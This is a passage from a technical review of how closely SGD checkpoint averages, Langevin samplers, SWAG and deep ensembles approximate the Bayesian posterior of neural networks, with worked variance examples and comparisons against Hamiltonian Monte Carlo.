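The last method fits a Gaussian to the posterior directly. Plain SGD approximates the posterior better than this method on two of the three problems, but only SGD with the full preconditioner comes close on all three. The full preconditioner has D² entries, too many for a neural network. A diagonal one is small enough to use, but it hardly helped, and on the skin data it did worse than a single learning rate. A single learning rate is itself a diagonal preconditioner with equal entries, so the best diagonal preconditioner cannot do worse. Either the formula did not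 give the best diagonal preconditioner or the measurement was inaccurate.

The protein result also looks too large for the theory to explain. At ε*, the divergence reduces to −½ log|NAΣ|. With eight features, a divergence of 1,000 would require the variance in a typical direction to be about 10^100 times too small. Something other than the predicted mismatch in shape must have contributed, perhaps a run that had not yet settled.

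### Why raw checkpoints have the wrong shape

The mismatch is easiest to see when the model is well specified, meaning that it could have generated the data. With enough data, the covariance of the single-example gradients then equals the curvature, BBᵀ = A. The covariance equation becomes ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S)A, and its solution is

Σ = (ε/2S) I

The iterates (the successive weights of a run) spread equally in all directions, whatever the shape of the loss around the minimum. In a steep direction the pull towards the minimum is stronger, but the gradient noise is stronger by the same factor, so the two cancel. The posterior, by contrast, has covariance A⁻¹/N, so it is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones.

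Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures 10 and 0.1, and is trained on N = 1000 examples in batches of S = 10. The posterior variances are 1/(1000 × 10) = 0.0001 in the steep direction and 1/(1000 × 0.1) = 0.01 in the flat one. The best constant learning rate is ε* = 2 × 0.01 × 2/10.1, or about 0.004, which gives the SGD iterates a variance of 0.004/20 = 0.0002 in both directions. This is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and one fiftieth of it in the flat one.

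This lopsided compromise comes from the choice of KL divergence. KL(q‖p) heavily penalises draws where the posterior has almost no probability, but only lightly penalises missing plausible regions. Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), gives a rate of 0.101 in this example and a variance of about 0.005 in both directions, which is 50 times too wide in the steep direction and half the right value in the flat one. No single rate gives the right variance in both directions, but the exact preconditioner does, with a step of 0.002 in the steep direction and 0.2 in the flat one.

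The distribution of SGD's iterates would have the same shape as the posterior if the gradient noise were isotropic (equally strong in all directions). With BBᵀ = σ²I, the covariance equation gives Σ = (εσ²/2S)A⁻¹. This is the covariance of a tempered posterior with temperature T = εNσ²/(2S), if the prior is tempered along with the likelihood. Maddox and colleagues simulated SGD with isotropic noise on a two-dimensional bowl-shaped loss and got the correct Gaussian. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still uses this result, treating SGD with small steps and small batches as a sampler of a tempered posterior, provided that the noise covariance changes slowly and every direction has some noise. But when the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature, as in the well-specified model, the iterates spread equally in all directions at every learning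 rate.

### Averaging over one pass through the data

Averages of successive iterates match the posterior's shape much more closely than single iterates do. In a direction with curvature a, the weights stay correlated for about 1/(εa) steps. A stretch of T steps is equivalent to about Tεa/2 independent draws, so averaging over it divides the single-iterate variance ε/(2S) by that number, giving 1/(STa), which does not depend on the learning rate. If the stretch covers one pass through the data, T = N/S and the variance is 1/(Na), the same as the posterior's. Flat directions have more variance because the weights move slowly along them, so averaging cancels less of the variation.

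Mandt and colleagues turned this into a sampler. It runs SGD at a constant rate, averages the weights over each pass through the data, and treats each average as one posterior sample. They also argue that no sampler using only batch gradients can produce samples faster than one per pass, because averaging those samples would then locate the minimum faster than Polyak and Juditsky's optimal rate.

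The calculation above needs a pass to be much longer than the time the weights take to forget their position. Without that condition, the variance of a one-pass average is

(1/(Na)) · [1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x], with x = εNa/S

In the two-weight example with ε = 0.1, x is 100 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, and the averages have variances of about 0.0001 and 0.0037 respectively.

| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
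|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| SGD at ε* | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| SGD with full preconditioner | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| One-pass averages, ε = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 |

The flat direction is still too narrow by a factor of 2.7. At this learning rate εa = 1 in the steep direction, so the small-step assumption fails there, but an exact calculation in discrete steps gives the same two variances. A higher rate would widen the flat direction, but SGD becomes unstable in the steep direction at ε = 0.2, where the formula still gives only 0.0057 in the flat direction. Mandt and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between width and stability. The method needs a dataset that is large relative to the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, which is 100 here and often far greater in neural networks.

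Successive averages are also correlated. In the example, the same process implies a correlation of 0.54 between the averages from one pass and the next in the flat direction, and almost none in the steep direction.

Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) call the claim of one true posterior sample per pass erroneous in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*. They develop the theory rigorously as the dataset grows, and show that the terms Mandt and colleagues neglect are not small after a single pass. In their simulation, the simple formula matched averages over eight passes but not over one. An average over eight passes has about an eighth of the posterior's variance, so its deviations from the minimum must be multiplied by √8 to match the posterior's spread. In the two-weight example this gives 0.0088 in the flat direction, much closer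 to 0.01, but each sample now takes eight passes.

Negrea and colleagues also show that if the model is misspecified, the averages have a covariance proportional to A⁻¹CA⁻¹, which describes how much the best-fitting weights would change with a new dataset. The Bayesian posterior still has covariance A⁻¹/N. The two agree for a well-specified model but can differ a lot otherwise, in which case even well-tuned averages measure a useful kind of uncertainty that is different from the posterior's.

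For checkpoint averaging in practice, the theory supports averaging the weights within each pass and then averaging the predictions of the resulting models, which is an unusual combination. An ensemble of raw checkpoints has a different shape from the posterior. SWA averages the weights over many passes into one model, which gets closer to the minimum the longer SWA runs. In this idealised setting, SWA therefore estimates the centre of the posterior but not its spread.

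### What fails in deep networks

Negrea and colleagues' theorem does not require the loss to be convex, but it assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the dataset grows, and that the loss curves upward in every direction at the point where the weights settle. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and their loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions.

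Maddox and colleagues checked the assumptions on the image networks they used for SWAG. They estimated the gradient noise of VGG-16 and ResNet-164 during training on CIFAR-100 and used it to compute ε*. The resulting rates were between about 1 and 4, while practical rates are 0.1 or lower. Taken literally, this would mean that ordinary training spreads the weights far too little, since the variance is proportional to the rate. But the curvature assumption fails too. At the end of training, the curvature of ResNet-164 ranged from −272 to 3,580. Along a direction of negative curvature, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process moves away from the centre and has no stationary distribution.

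One of their checks was more favourable. Late in training, while the learning rate was constant, the total variance of the gradients was nearly constant, as the theory requires. This does not show that the full covariance matrix was constant, because variance could shift between weights without changing the total.

Maddox and colleagues suspect that ε* comes out too high because its formula contains D, the number of weights, although most combinations of weights may have almost no gradient noise. Linear algebra supports this, because C is the covariance of N vectors and so its rank, the number of independent directions it covers, is at most N − 1. With 50,000 images and 10 million weights, SGD has noise in at most 0.5 per cent of the directions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2018), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured ranks of about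 0.3 to 2 per cent of the number of weights.

Without noise in a direction, the weights stop moving in that direction, or never move if the loss is flat there. The posterior is widest in those flat directions, because the data don't constrain the weights there and the prior alone determines the width. SGD therefore varies least where the posterior varies most. *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) avoids this in simpler, linear problems by using SGD only for the directions that the data inform and drawing the others directly from the prior. This works because those problems can be separated into known directions, which isn't possible for a deep network.

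The remaining noise can also disappear if the model fits its training data exactly. With squared error, the gradient of one example is proportional to its residual, the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) analyses linear regression and splits the noise into a part made of the residuals at the best fit and a part that grows with the distance from it. If the best fit is exact, both parts are zero there, so SGD reaches it and stops. Every later checkpoint is identical, even at a high learning rate, although the posterior still has width. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, usually prevents an exact fit, but the noise can still be very small when a network nearly fits its training data.

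When the fit is not exact, part of the noise grows as the weights move away from the optimum, so large deviations are more common than under a Gaussian. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that the stationary distribution of a simple regression model has heavy tails. For any fixed learning rate, its moments (the averages of successive powers of the weights) are finite only up to an order that depends on the rate, whereas a Gaussian posterior has finite moments of every order. If this happens in linear regression, Gaussian noise with a constant covariance is a doubtful assumption for a deep network.

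Chaudhari and Soatto study the path of the weights as well as their spread. They prove that SGD performs a kind of Bayesian approximation, but for a potential, or effective loss, that equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic. In the two-weight example, the training loss is a long valley, while the effective loss is a round bowl. When the axes of the noise don't line up with the axes of the bowl, the weights also circulate around the minimum in a preferred direction. They found signs of this in real networks, where the movements of the weights late in training had strong slow components and long-lasting correlations, unlike random jitter around a point. They describe the most likely paths as closed loops, or limit cycles.

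Stochastic gradient descent samples from the wrong distribution because it visits regions in proportions set by the effective loss. Circulation alone would not bias the sampling, since a process can move in loops and still visit every region in the right proportion. But slow loops make a short stretch of the trajectory unrepresentative, because nearby checkpoints all come from the same part of the loop.

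### Schedules, Adam and normalisation

Most training runs deliberately depart from the theory by lowering the learning rate towards the end, which shrinks Σ. *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (2019) shows that SGD becomes noiseless gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Snapshot ensembles save each member when the rate is close to zero, so under this theory a snapshot should sit near the bottom of its basin instead of sampling from across it, and any useful variety among snapshots has to come from the restarts. SWA and SWAG use a high constant rate, which is closer to what Mandt and colleagues assume.

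Large language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients. Near a minimum, the gradients are mostly noise, so this works like a diagonal preconditioner that divides by the square root of the noise variance. Sampling the posterior requires dividing by the variance itself. Mandt and colleagues derive the best learning rate for such square-root preconditioners. In the two-weight example, that rate gives variances of about 0.0002 in the steep direction and 0.002 in the flat one, which differ by a factor of 10. The posterior's variances differ by a factor of 100, and those of plain SGD are equal. This example assumes that the directions of interest line up with individual weights. In a real network they generally don't, and a diagonal preconditioner then helps less.

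Normalisation layers cause a further mismatch. They rescale a layer's outputs, so multiplying all the weights before them by a constant leaves the network's function unchanged. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the overall length of those weights, and the prior alone determines it in the posterior. In SGD, weight decay shrinks the weights while gradient noise lengthens them. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) derives the length at which these effects balance, which grows as the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. Doubling the learning rate makes the weights 19 per cent longer, although it changes neither the data nor the prior. The length itself doesn't affect predictions, but a step of a given size turns longer weights by a smaller angle and so changes the function less.

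These results apply within a single basin. Mandt and colleagues note that the time SGD needs to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier, which is why they can treat the process as stationary. For the same reason, a single run cannot sample different basins in proportion to their posterior probability. Where it ends up depends on where it started and which regions training can reach. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) includes this dependence in its theory by describing SGD's distribution as the posterior reweighted by how accessible each region is. On that account, SGD gives some regions more weight than the posterior does because it cannot reasonably reach the others.

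### Langevin dynamics: adding noise on purpose

A sampler can avoid most of these problems by supplying its own noise. Langevin dynamics takes a gradient step and then adds a random kick of exactly the right size:

w ← w − εg(w) + √(2ε/N) z

where g is the gradient over the whole dataset. The kicks are equally strong in all directions. For a quadratic loss they give Σ = A⁻¹/N, the posterior covariance, with no need to know the curvature. For a general loss, the posterior is still the stationary distribution in the limit of small steps. The noise does not vanish when the data are fitted exactly, and it reaches every direction.

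The full gradient is expensive, so Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed using a batch gradient instead in 2011. Their method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), therefore has two sources of noise. Under the four assumptions, its covariance equation is

ΣA + AΣ = (2/N) I + (ε/S) BBᵀ

The first term comes from the added noise and the second from the batches. Since the equation is linear, its solution is the posterior covariance plus the covariance of plain SGD. SGLD at a constant rate therefore always samples from a distribution wider than the posterior. In the two-weight example at ε = 0.01, its variance is 0.0006 in the steep direction, six times the posterior variance, and 0.0105 in the flat direction, which is nearly correct.

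Lowering the step size shrinks the error. As *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) explains, the batch noise in each step is proportional to the step size and the added noise to its square root, so the added noise dominates when steps are small. But small steps make the sampler slow. In the example, ε has to fall to 0.0002 to bring the variance in the steep direction within 10 per cent of the posterior variance. The weights' position in the flat direction then takes about 50,000 steps, or 500 passes through the data, to become nearly independent of its earlier value. With the best decreasing schedule, the error after K steps falls only as K^(−1/3), so cutting the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.

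Many users of SGLD keep the rate ε constant. Brosse and colleagues prove that for large N, SGLD can then behave much like SGD and stay far from the posterior. This happens because the posterior narrows as the dataset grows, but the spread that batch noise adds to the samples does not. They also analyse an earlier remedy that uses control variates. From each batch gradient, the method subtracts the gradient that the same batch gives at the minimum. The full gradient at the minimum is zero, so this leaves the average step unchanged, while the batch noise cancels near the minimum. They prove that the corrected sampler is about as accurate as Langevin dynamics with full gradients and needs much less computation for large datasets. However, the proof requires a convex loss with a single minimum, and the user has to find that minimum first.

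Preconditioning can matter as much as the added noise. Negrea and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to one million airline flights. Plain SGD needed about 150 passes through the data for each roughly independent draw, SGD with a full preconditioner needed about one, and preconditioned SGLD needed about two. Mandt and colleagues conclude from their table of KL divergences that the preconditioner is the most important factor. Their results only partly support this, because SGLD without a preconditioner came far closer to the posterior than plain SGD did on the wine and protein data, though not on the skin data.

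Theorists often assume Langevin training because it makes the trained network a posterior sample by construction. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), for instance, the temperature of the added noise and the strength of weight decay determine the prior and the noise level of the matching Bayesian model. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses the same equivalence and points out that batch noise in ordinary SGD is more structured than the Gaussian noise the theory assumes. Such results therefore apply to networks trained with SGD only if that structure does not affect their predictions.

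## How close do checkpoint ensembles come to the true posterior of a neural network?

The theory predicts that SGD in a deep network samples from the wrong distribution, but not how large an error this causes in the network's predictions. Within one basin, researchers can compare the spread of the checkpoints with the shape of the loss, since they can compute that shape at any point. Comparing the ensemble's predictions with those of the true posterior is much harder, because it requires reliable samples from that posterior. For a small image network, these samples took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data.

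### The shape of one basin

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG's Gaussian with the posterior for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. They took the leading eigenvectors of the Gaussian's covariance matrix, which are the directions in weight space where the checkpoints varied most. From the mean w̄, they moved a distance t along each eigenvector v and computed the training loss, including weight decay:

φ(t) = L(w̄ + t·v/‖v‖)

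The posterior is wide in directions where φ rises slowly, and SWAG tended to have more variance there. Maddox and colleagues also plotted the loss over the plane of the first two eigenvectors and over the plane of the third and fourth. The contours lined up well with the axes of the Gaussian, and the plots for other networks looked similar.

The checkpoints' variance matches the width of the basin better than the theory suggests. If the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, the weights should spread equally in all directions, and Maddox and colleagues remark that one might even expect SGD to vary most in the steep directions. However, the test takes its directions from the SGD trajectory, and a run can only move far where the loss stays low, so some relation between the two was likely from the start.

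The plots also show only relative widths. The loss one posterior standard deviation from the minimum is only 1/(2N) higher, or 0.00001 for 50,000 images, which is too small to see on the plots. Maddox and colleagues judged the overall scale by how well SWAG predicted. They multiplied the covariance by several constants and got the best NLL with 0.25 and 0.5, although the posterior has only one correct scale.

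The test does not cover most directions in weight space. With K = 20, the low-rank part of the Gaussian spans at most 20 directions. In a network with a million weights, a random direction has on average at most 0.002% of its squared length in that subspace, so the low-rank part gives it almost no variance. Maddox and colleagues therefore expect SWAG to underestimate the posterior's width in random directions.

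The missing directions may matter because moving along a direction where the training loss is flat can still change the predictions for unfamiliar inputs, which is where BMA's predictions should be uncertain. We can only tell how serious the omission is by comparing predictions.

### A reference posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, built a reference for such comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior density. It produces each sample as follows:

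1. Give the particle a random velocity.
2. Follow its motion for a fixed time in many small steps, computing the gradient over the whole training set at each one.
3. Accept the end point with a probability that corrects for the error of the finite steps. Otherwise, repeat the old sample.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) has no batch noise because it computes gradients on the full dataset. Its final accept-or-reject step removes the bias that a finite step size causes in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). In the long run, HMC's samples therefore come from the true posterior.

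The heavy computation comes from the second step. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues set the travel time to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. In a Gaussian of that width, the particle completes a quarter of an oscillation in that time. Its final position then depends only on its random starting velocity, so the new sample is independent of the old one. For the image networks, α² was 1/5 and the step size was 0.00001, which gives 70,248 steps per sample. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each, leaving 720. This took about 61 million passes through the data, about 200,000 times as many as a 300-epoch SWAG run. They ran the computation on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

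This choice of travel time assumes that the prior largely sets the posterior's width in a big network, which they also checked empirically. If so, two independent posterior samples of a million weights, each with a variance of 0.2, would typically be √(2 × 0.2 × 1,000,000), or about 630 units, apart in weight space. Successive FGE checkpoints of ResNet-164 were about 7 units apart, and snapshots about 40. The networks and priors differ, so only the rough size of the gap is informative. Networks with distant weights can also compute similar functions.

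The main experiments used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, and a text network on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. To give the posterior a clear meaning, the researchers left two usual methods out of the image training. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, and did not use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The reference therefore comes from somewhat different networks than those in most work on checkpoint averaging.

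Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked convergence by dividing the variance of all chains pooled together by the average variance within a chain. This ratio, R̂, is close to 1 if a single chain covers the same range as all the chains together. It was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB. For the weights themselves, most ratios were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. Some of this difference may be harmless, since chains can settle on different weights that define equivalent networks. They acknowledge that no check can rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the posterior probability.

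### How close the cheaper methods came

They compared each method's predictions p with the HMC predictions p̂ in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both give the same top label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the test images:

(1/n) Σ_i ½ Σ_y |p̂(y|x_i) − p(y|x_i)|

For the coin in the first section, BMA predicted heads with probability 0.67 and the single best hypothesis predicted it with probability 0.80, so the total variation distance between the two predictions is 0.13.

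The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns use CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other corruptions added. The deep ensemble had 50 members. Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian to the posterior and treats all weights as independent. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted (%) | Total variation, corrupted |
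|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 72.0 | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 79.0 | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
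| SGHMC, cyclical rate and preconditioner | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 | 79.7 | 0.205 |

The first row shows how much HMC differs from itself, which is roughly the best score another method could get. On the ordinary test images, the deep ensemble closes about 65 per cent of the gap in total variation between the single network and that row, compared with about 78 per cent for SGHMC with a cyclical learning rate and 47 per cent for variational inference. The agreement scores are less impressive than they look, because accurate methods must agree on most images. HMC is right on 89.6 per cent of the images and the deep ensemble on 88.5 per cent, so they must agree on at least 78 per cent.

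In the scores that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues report, SGLD and SGHMC have a slightly better total variation on CIFAR-10 than deep ensembles, although they write the opposite. On corrupted images, the deep ensemble agrees with HMC more often than either sampler does. Overall, deep ensembles and basic Langevin samplers seem to come about equally close to the HMC reference, and both come closer than variational inference.

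Deep ensembles and variational inference had the best calibration, but SGLD and the preconditioned sampler matched HMC's confidence more closely, so good predictions did not imply closeness to the posterior. Deep ensembles were more confident than HMC, and SGLD was slightly less confident. Under individual types of corruption, SGLD and the preconditioned sampler behaved more like deep ensembles than like HMC.

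The comparison doesn't include plain checkpoint ensembles, snapshot ensembles, FGE, SWA or SWAG. The samplers it includes can work in a single run, but they deliberately add noise, and the SGLD run lasted 10,000 epochs. SWAG appears only in a separate experiment on small regression problems, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. For that experiment, the researchers compared test scores, taking SWAG's from an earlier paper, but didn't measure how far SWAG's predictions were from HMC's.

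Of the methods in the table, SGHMC with a cyclical learning rate is the most similar to a snapshot ensemble, and it came closest to the reference. This suggests that a cyclical schedule can help a single run, but it doesn't show that snapshot ensembles would do equally well, because they add no noise to the gradients.

### Differences within one run and between runs

That study did not measure the distance from an ordinary checkpoint ensemble to the posterior, but other experiments show how much variety such an ensemble lacks. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared checkpoints from the same run with networks trained from different random starts. The experiments on CIFAR-10 used two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer residual network, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. Independently trained networks had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and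 disagreed on many labels, while checkpoints from one run were similar in both weights and predictions.

They also drew new networks from around a trained one in several ways. Two of these, a diagonal Gaussian and a low-rank Gaussian, both fitted to the last stretch of training, resemble parts of SWAG. They then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that fit none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For five networks from each source, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction and is zero if the networks predict the same probabilities.

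| Source of the five networks | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian (rank 5) | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Checkpoints from one run diverged about 40 per cent as much as independent runs, and the Gaussians diverged even less. A Bayesian average should include hypotheses that disagree on inputs like these, so an ensemble from one run is likely to be too confident.

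This result depends partly on the learning rate. Fort and colleagues lowered it during training, whereas SWAG and FGE use high or cyclical rates to keep the weights moving. In the FGE experiments, members from one run disagreed nearly three quarters as often as independent networks. A schedule designed for variety can therefore produce much of the variety found among independent networks, at least on images similar to the training data.

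Disagreement alone is easy to produce by damaging a network, so Fort and colleagues compared it with accuracy. They calculated how often two networks with accuracies a and b would disagree if their errors were independent. With C classes, the rate is

a(1−b) + b(1−a) + (1−a)(1−b)(C−2)/(C−1)

For two networks with 90 per cent accuracy on ten classes, the limit is 19 per cent. Independent runs fell short of it but came closer than networks drawn from around one solution. The networks from around one solution lost accuracy as they became more varied. The advantage of independent runs grew with harder problems and more powerful networks.

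Fort and colleagues also ran a cyclical sampler that adds noise to its gradients, with three cycles of 50 epochs, and found significantly less variety between its cycles than between independent runs. Yet in the HMC comparison, a sampler with a cyclical learning rate came closer to the posterior than the deep ensemble did. The experiments used different networks and training lengths, so the results don't contradict each other, but more variety does not necessarily mean a better approximation to the posterior.

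The HMC results suggest that a single trajectory can represent the posterior, despite its many basins. One HMC chain produced nearly as much variety in predictions as several chains did. For some test images, the probability a single chain assigned to the correct label moved between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues infer that regions with very different predictions are connected, and that a sampler can move between them. Fort and colleagues also found low-loss paths between independent solutions, along which the predictions changed substantially. Checkpoint ensembles therefore seem to lack variety because SGD covers little of this connected region.

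### MultiSWAG

Wilson and Izmailov extend SWAG to several basins. Their method, MultiSWAG, trains M networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and uses the mixture as an approximate posterior:

p(w|D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m N(w̄_m, Σ_m)

MultiSWAG draws 20 networks from each of the M Gaussians and averages all 20 × M predictions. Training takes about as long as for a deep ensemble of M networks, but prediction takes 20 times as much computation. A variant, MultiSWA, uses only the means w̄_m, so it runs M networks per input.

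The mixture, with one Gaussian in each basin, gives every basin the same weight, whereas the posterior weights each basin by its total probability. Suppose one basin holds 90 per cent of the posterior and predicts a class with probability 0.9, while a second holds 10 per cent and predicts it with probability 0.3. BMA gives 0.84, but the mixture gives 0.60, even if each Gaussian matches the posterior within its basin exactly. More training runs would fix this only if nine times as many ended in the first basin as in the second.

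Wilson and Izmailov tested the method with a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 test images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Under Gaussian blur, MultiSWAG and MultiSWA had a lower NLL than deep ensembles at every level with few training runs. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a much lower NLL than deep ensembles even with many runs. The other corruptions showed similar trends.

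These results show that MultiSWAG is useful, but they don't measure how close it comes to the posterior. HMC itself did badly on corrupted images, so a method can score well on them because it differs from the exact Bayesian average.

Sampling within each basin doesn't always help. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, trained ensembles of up to 16 networks on CIFAR-10, using three architectures. Each run ended with ten epochs at a small constant learning rate. Keeping all ten checkpoints from these epochs gave almost the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) as keeping only the final one, although adding more runs improved the score throughout. Holodnak and Wollaber suggest that a larger learning rate might have made the extra checkpoints more useful. MultiSWAG does collect its checkpoints at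 a high learning rate.

Recent comparisons still favour several runs over one. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls approximations around a single solution crude because a network has many different solutions. In the tests on text, medical and regression data in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), SWAG was competitive on some measures, but a deep ensemble did better on the main predictive ones. In one experiment, SWAG's stored state was 3.6 times as large as the deep ensemble's.

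### Do deep ensembles count as Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles approximate BMA, although the paper that introduced them and several later comparisons presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. BMA computes an integral, and estimating an integral does not require random samples from the posterior. Choosing a few points that represent the regions contributing most to the integral can be more efficient.

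In the coin example, the posterior probabilities were 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60 for chances of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and exact BMA gives a prediction of 0.67. Averaging the two most plausible hypotheses with equal weight comes close, at 0.65. Two random draws from the posterior would both be 0.8 in 36 per cent of cases, giving a prediction of 0.80. However, adding the third hypothesis to the equal-weight average makes it worse, lowering the prediction to 0.50. Posterior samples are less efficient at first, but their average converges to the exact BMA prediction as more are drawn.

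BMA assumes that one hypothesis is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. With enough data, the average collapses onto that hypothesis. Some ensembles instead combine models into a richer one that no single member could represent, so they keep averaging however much data they have. Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles collapse as BMA does, because they retrain the same architecture on the same data.

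Their most direct evidence comes from a regression problem with one input, small enough that they could closely approximate the true predictive distribution by combining 200 HMC chains. They compared this with the predictions of a deep ensemble of 50 networks and of variational inference that treats the weights as independent. Between clusters of training points, where the data don't determine the function, the deep ensemble was about as uncertain as HMC, while variational inference was far too confident. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between each method's predictive distribution and HMC's, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It fell quickly as they added networks to the deep ensemble but hardly changed as they drew more samples from the variational approximation.

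D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, got the opposite result on a similar problem, also with one input, two clusters of training points and an HMC reference. Their deep ensemble failed to capture the uncertainty between the clusters. The two experiments used different data and training set-ups. Together they show that a deep ensemble can match the posterior in a simple case, but that independent training does not guarantee it. Neither experiment included checkpoints from one run.

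D'Angelo and Fortuin object that finding varied solutions is different from sampling them in the right proportions. As a deep ensemble grows, its average converges to the average over the outcomes of training, whatever their posterior probabilities. In linear regression, for example, if the loss has a single minimum and every run converges to it, all members are identical, so the ensemble has no spread, although the posterior does. In a neural network, the members differ only because of random starting weights, batch noise and the number of separate solutions that training can reach. D'Angelo and Fortuin also cite evidence that this variety shrinks as networks grow, until the ensemble has the same test error as a single network.

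Several theoretical papers try to connect the two positions. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states assumptions under which a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search for one good setting of the weights with a search for a good probability distribution over weights. This makes a non-convex problem convex and brings deep ensembles and variational inference into a single theory. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) states another position in its title. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand, so a deep ensemble could be Bayesian under a learned prior and still disagree with HMC, which samples from the posterior under a fixed prior.

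The disagreement is partly about what "Bayesian" means. Deep ensembles have a fair claim to the term if it only requires a reasonable estimate of the predictive integral, since they came about as close to HMC as SGLD did. Ordinary deep ensembles don't qualify if the term requires convergence to the posterior as members are added. Gillis and Trappenberg report both views in their 2026 survey and note that the method still lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches.

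Checkpoint ensembles also do better by the weaker standard, because it allows members that come from an optimiser. But Wilson and Izmailov's argument depends on the members representing different plausible functions, and checkpoints from one run usually represent fewer of these than independent runs do.

### Changing the ensemble to match the posterior

A small change to training can supply some of the missing spread. Gillis and Trappenberg describe anchored ensembles, in which weight decay pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. Each member stays near its draw where the data barely constrain the weights, so the ensemble keeps the prior's spread there, but the members move towards similar solutions where the data are informative.

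D'Angelo and Fortuin instead train all the members together and make them repel each other. They measure the similarity of two members with a kernel, such as

k(w_i, w_j) = exp(−‖w_i − w_j‖²/h)

which is 1 if their weights are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. The number h sets the range of the repulsion. At each step, member i moves according to

w_i ← w_i + ε[∇log p(w_i|D) − Σ_j ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j)]

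where the gradients are with respect to w_i. The first term pulls the member towards higher posterior density, as ordinary training does. The second pushes it away from places where the members are crowded together.

This particular repulsion has a Bayesian justification. Let ρ be the distribution of the members. Moving each member along ∇log p(w|D) − ∇log ρ(w) makes the KL divergence from ρ to the posterior fall as fast as possible, in a precise sense. The movement stops when ρ equals the posterior, because the two gradients then cancel everywhere. The fraction in the update rule estimates ∇log ρ from the positions of the members. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the estimate becomes exact as the number of members goes to infinity, so the ensemble converges to the posterior. A practical ensemble has only a few members, each with millions of weights, so its estimate can be poor.

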